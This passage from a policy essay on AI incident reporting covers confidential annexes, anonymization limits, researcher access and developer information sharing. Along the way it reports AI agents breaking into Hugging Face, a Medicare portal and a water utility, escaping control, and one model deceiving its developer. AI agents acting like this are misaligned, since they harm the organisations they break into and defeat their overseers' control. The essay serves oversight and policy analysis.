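Fear of lawsuits could also explain the limits on the outside investigation. A full account of the May and June warnings might help Bonta or a plaintiff show that OpenAI should have acted sooner. If a use restriction had covered the findings, OpenAI might have let the investigators examine its decisions as well as its agents. Nobody can test this, because no such protection was available.

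However, confidentiality didn't guarantee prompt or complete reports. The AI Office found OpenAI's submission insufficient even though the office is bound by a duty of secrecy. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. That explanation concerns the company's procedures more than fear of publicity.

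Confidentiality also can't help with an incident that a company hasn't noticed or doesn't take seriously. Anthropic couldn't have reported the Philadelphia tip in August because it didn't know about the tip. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the June 27 alert and decided that the test could continue, so they probably wouldn't have thought to report it to the government either. A duty to report near misses might have changed that decision by making someone check whether the alert qualified.

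Publicity may have encouraged disclosure in at least one case. Anthropic announced its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's statement, when journalists and other developers were already asking how common such incidents were. The timing is only suggestive, but it is evidence that public attention does not always make companies say less.

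## Publishing part of a report, or publishing it later

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI issued a short statement, followed it with a report, and gave outsiders private access. A law could require arrangements like these instead of leaving them to the company. Officials would then have several options between publishing a whole report and withholding it.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed giving different information to different recipients. Government would get everything, including details of training runs. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, but not the model's architecture, training methods or data. Kolt and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear what to withhold, because a technique for controlling a model can be both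 a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Their scheme has no tier for the general public.

### A short notice and a closed annex

An authority could add the public by splitting each report in two. It would publish a notice containing the harmless fields and keep the technical details in a closed annex. After the invoice fraud, the notice might read:

> Between March 3 and 9, criminals used Larkfield's chatbot to write false invoices, and several hospitals paid them. Hospitals should recheck that week's payments. Larkfield has changed a filter and says the change stops most attempts, but we have not tested that claim. We are withholding the prompts and Larkfield's detection methods because they would help other criminals.

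American accident investigators already publish some evidence only in part. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript, but the law forbids it to release the recording.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the failure, or for a court. It also recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories, as in VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording security breaches. Categories are less likely to reveal a secret by accident. But readers couldn't interpret Tesla's robotaxi crashes from the coded fields alone, which is a good reason to keep a few sentences of narrative.

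A short notice can also mislead people if it gives the wrong cause for an incident. OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive, which the outside investigators later disputed, could have led other developers to protect the wrong part of a test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines will produce premature and unreliable reports if they assume the cause has already been fully analyzed. The first notice should therefore leave the cause blank or mark it as provisional, and the authority should correct it later. Someone who has read the annex could also state whether the missing material would change readers' understanding of the incident, as METR's investigators did.

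The staff time required depends on how many incidents the law covers. If each notice takes two hours to write and check, three incidents a year would take six hours, while 1,000 near misses a year would occupy one full-time employee.

### Release after a fix or a fixed period

An authority could publish the confidential annex once the developer has fixed the flaw, as software companies do at the end of an embargo, or after a set period. Neither rule works well alone, because the developer may never fully fix the flaw, and the set period may end while the attack still works.

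A sensible rule would combine them. The authority would publish the annex after the fix or after six months, whichever came first, unless an official gave a written reason for waiting and set a new date. Larkfield would then have to argue for keeping the annex secret longer, whereas under most current rules a journalist has to argue for disclosure.

Developers could fairly object that Larkfield's old prompts might still work on a rival's model, or on downloaded copies that nobody can update. Officials could test the prompts on current models before releasing them and hold back any that still work. Dziemian and colleagues ran a similar check before publishing their 95 attacks.

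Delaying publication makes more sense for prompts than for facts about a company's conduct. People injured in California generally have two years to sue. If the Office of Emergency Services released Larkfield's admission about the two failed tests after three years, an injured worker who had never suspected negligence might learn of the admission too late to use it in a lawsuit. A long delay that lawmakers intended as a security measure would also protect companies from lawsuits.

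### Why three incidents can't stay anonymous

Aggregated reports, which publish only counts and patterns, may not avoid these problems. There are so few frontier developers that the counts can identify a company almost as easily as its name would.

Suppose a reporting law covers five companies, and three of them report one incident each in 2027. The authority publishes the month and type of each incident and mentions that each came from a different company.

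| Month | Type of incident | Harm | What the press has reported | Companies it could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Theft of model weights | One injury | One developer announced a theft that month | 1 |
| June | Loss of control | One injury | A worker with a broken arm sued Larkfield | 1 |
| October | Model deceived its developer | None | Nothing | 3 |

Anyone with a search engine can identify the first two companies. No news story covers the October incident, but the reader can rule out the two companies already identified, which leaves three. A rival that is one of those three and didn't file the report has only two candidates left. If one of them has publicly denied any such behavior, the rival can infer that the other filed the report.

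Real incidents would be just as easy to match to a company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts public statements that would let readers identify OpenAI from an anonymous entry reading "July, agents broke into another AI company". Readers could also identify Anthropic from the words "government website" and the months that Hoefer gives for the visa applications.

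Statistical agencies usually deal with this by suppressing small counts. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't publish counts from 1 to 10. Suppose the AI authority is less strict and withholds only counts of 1 and 2.

| Type of incident | True count | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | 1 | Hidden |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | Hidden |
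| Deception | 1 | Hidden |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** |

Readers could still work out the three hidden numbers. Each is at least one and they add up to three, so each must be one. To prevent this, the authority would have to hide the zero as well. That would leave 16 possible combinations, although anyone who knew about the theft and the lawsuit could narrow them to four. The authority would also have to drop the months, since no month or even quarter had more than one incident. Only the yearly total of three incidents would remain, and Medicare's rule would hide that too.

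Waiting for a category to reach five incidents would take five years if one incident of that type occurred each year. Combining California's figures with New York's and Illinois's wouldn't help much, because the same companies would often be reporting the same events. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends making categories broad enough that each contains enough reports, even though readers lose detail.

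Kolt and colleagues also favor removing names from some reports to protect developers' reputations, but they recognize that readers may still be able to identify the developer. They would remove names mainly from copies sent to other companies and experts, and would give the names to any government body that can keep them secure.

### What California can publish in January

The Office of Emergency Services faces this problem now, because its first annual report is due on January 1, 2027. The report may cover very few incidents, or none, since state officials have already decided that the year's best-known incident didn't qualify. SB 53 requires "anonymized" information but doesn't define the word. The Office can describe what happened if it takes the word to mean leaving out names, but it may be able to publish little more than a total if it takes it to mean that nobody can identify the company.

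The second reading is better when a company has already announced the incident, because suppression would not keep it secret. When an incident isn't public, the Office could publish its type and the lesson for other developers but leave out the month.

The Office could also publish other useful information without identifying anyone, such as how many reports it received from members of the public, how many developers it believes the law covers, and whether all the reports arrived on time. If the total is zero, it should explain that no developer filed a qualifying report, since incidents may still have occurred.

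The Office could also check the total against public sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that policymakers support independent incident databases and use them to cross-check incident reports from industry. The Office could list the known incidents involving frontier developers that fell outside SB 53's definition. The Hugging Face break-in would then appear in California's report without the Office revealing anything confidential.

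Even an accurate total can mislead. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminologists' term for crimes that never reach the official statistics, the "dark figure". It cites a dataset from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, that moved the earliest known activity by the escaped agents from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. November would be two months before the first incident any company had disclosed.

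*Deviant Machines* recommends that regulators count contained cases as well as failures. Three escapes represent a 1% success rate if safeguards stopped 297 other attempts, but a 50% success rate if they stopped only three. However, developers would have to agree on what counts as an attempt, and the developer with the best monitoring would still find the most attempts.

### Access for vetted researchers

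Researchers could learn much more from the files than from the totals. An authority might let approved researchers read the annexes in a secure room and check their notes before they leave. Kolt and colleagues propose choosing people who have expertise that government lacks, are good at spotting how systems can go wrong, and can keep information secure. They would receive about as much information as participating developers do. They would also advise officials on what companies should report, which might help where a reporting form collects as little information as California's.

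Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others, ten readers would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and 50 would have about a 40% chance. Many research questions don't require the most dangerous material, though. Someone studying how long companies take to notice an incident needs dates and logs, not working prompts, so the authority could keep the prompts in a separate file with far fewer readers.

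Choosing the researchers is harder. If companies choose them, they can exclude their critics, and if researchers have to sign broad secrecy agreements, the public may gain nothing from their work. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better model. National regulators decide which researchers qualify for access to large online platforms' data, and those researchers must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. An AI authority could adopt the same conditions and limit its review of researchers' drafts to removing specific secrets.

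### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Other developers are best able to use a technical annex. Six already exchange some of this information under the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, which covers three categories.

| Category | Examples the Forum gives | What Larkfield might share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | The prompts behind the invoice fraud |
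| Threats | Likely attackers, methods of attack | Signs that the gang was using an account |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, offensive hacking, autonomy | How its agent got into the water utility |

The permitted uses include improving safeguards, monitoring, safety tests and incident plans. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

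Outsiders have few ways to check that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The Forum's May 2026 brief partly clarifies this by listing the permitted uses, but it doesn't give the number of warnings exchanged or any example of an improvement.

The agreement is also voluntary, so a member can keep quiet about a problem the others would want to know about. The other members made searches after OpenAI's July announcement. They could have started eight weeks earlier if OpenAI had warned them in May, when its staff saw an agent reach the internet.

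Companies such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba are outside the agreement, as are the many smaller businesses that run open-weight models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider the absence of these smaller businesses a serious gap. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that changed its strategy as it spread. Frontier developers might not see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that doesn't depend on them.

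The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. Kolt and colleagues would make membership reciprocal, so that only developers that contribute information receive it. This discourages free riders, but it could exclude a small company that has had no incidents and badly needs the warnings. Letting a company qualify by searching its records and reporting the result, even if it found nothing, would mostly solve this problem. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith, though someone would still have to detect when a member was withholding information.

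Six companies might also learn of a danger through a private exchange while no official knows about it. Lawmakers can keep sharing separate from reporting, as the Forum wishes, and still avoid this loophole by making the duty to report depend on what happened. Telling competitors would neither create that duty nor satisfy it.

### Outside review of closed files

If the public can't read a file, someone independent could read it and report on whether the company and the authority did their jobs. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a permanent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, find their root causes and recommend improvements. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

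GovAI's other recommendations would make those investigations more useful. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which couldn't tell whose agents had broken in. After an investigation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and the regulator would check that they had done so.

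Companies are becoming more willing to show their files to reviewers, at least those they have agreed to. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to their employees'. OpenAI has also backed mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress. A promise of access is weaker than a right to it, because the company can still choose who evaluates it and what they examine, as OpenAI did in August.

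Auditors may become too friendly with the companies that pay them. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act's response, which is to have the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal programs for Congress) check each year whether the auditors remain independent. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and collecting the fees from developers.

A legislative committee doesn't depend on the companies for fees, and its members can change the law if they find a problem. But legislators rarely have the technical knowledge to question an account of how a model failed, and they may be tempted to leak. Officials may also control what a committee publishes. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret files and marks its redactions with asterisks, but the government can require it to remove material. The committee sent its report on Russian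 interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public couldn't read it until July 2020, after a general election. If a committee reviewed AI incidents, the government would need a deadline for checking its reports for security.

Thorough reviews take a lot of time. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and covered only part of one incident. An authority could do this for a few serious cases a year, but would have to sample the near misses. Some of that sample should come from the developers' own logs, because a reviewer who reads only the authority's files will never find an incident that a company failed to report.

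### Where the proposals disagree

The main proposals agree that developers should learn from each other's incidents. They differ most on near misses and on who should check a company's account of an incident.

| | Kolt and colleagues | GovAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near misses** | Shared with government, participating developers and experts | Mandatory reports | Mostly voluntary sharing |
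| **Who gets the lessons** | Experts and developers that contribute | The whole industry | Members, with plans to expand |
| **Protection for companies** | Safe harbor from liability | Pilot schemes for safe harbor | Clearer legal protection for sharing |
| **Independent checks** | Approved auditors could help detect false reports | Investigations of serious cases | None proposed |

The Forum opposes mandatory reports of near misses. It argues that officials would receive so many that they'd overlook the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This concern applies to GovAI's proposal because it would cover incidents during training and evaluation.

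GovAI has the stronger argument after the events of 2026. Voluntary channels didn't bring OpenAI's early warnings to the public's attention or stop the tests. The volume of reports is a problem, but a regulator could require a full report for serious near misses and a monthly list for the rest, as NHTSA does with minor crashes. A minimum standard for testing would limit the temptation to test less. GovAI's idea of piloting safe harbors also seems wise, because there is little evidence on whether legal protection makes companies, as opposed to employees, more candid.

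The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is about how California carries out its existing law. It identifies triage, or how officials decide which incident reports need attention first, as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It also calls on California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, where he can bring its ideas directly into the state's work.

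Congress could cut that work short by passing the FRONTIER Act, which, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill doesn't make this override depend on its own requirements staying in force, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could remain with nothing to replace them.
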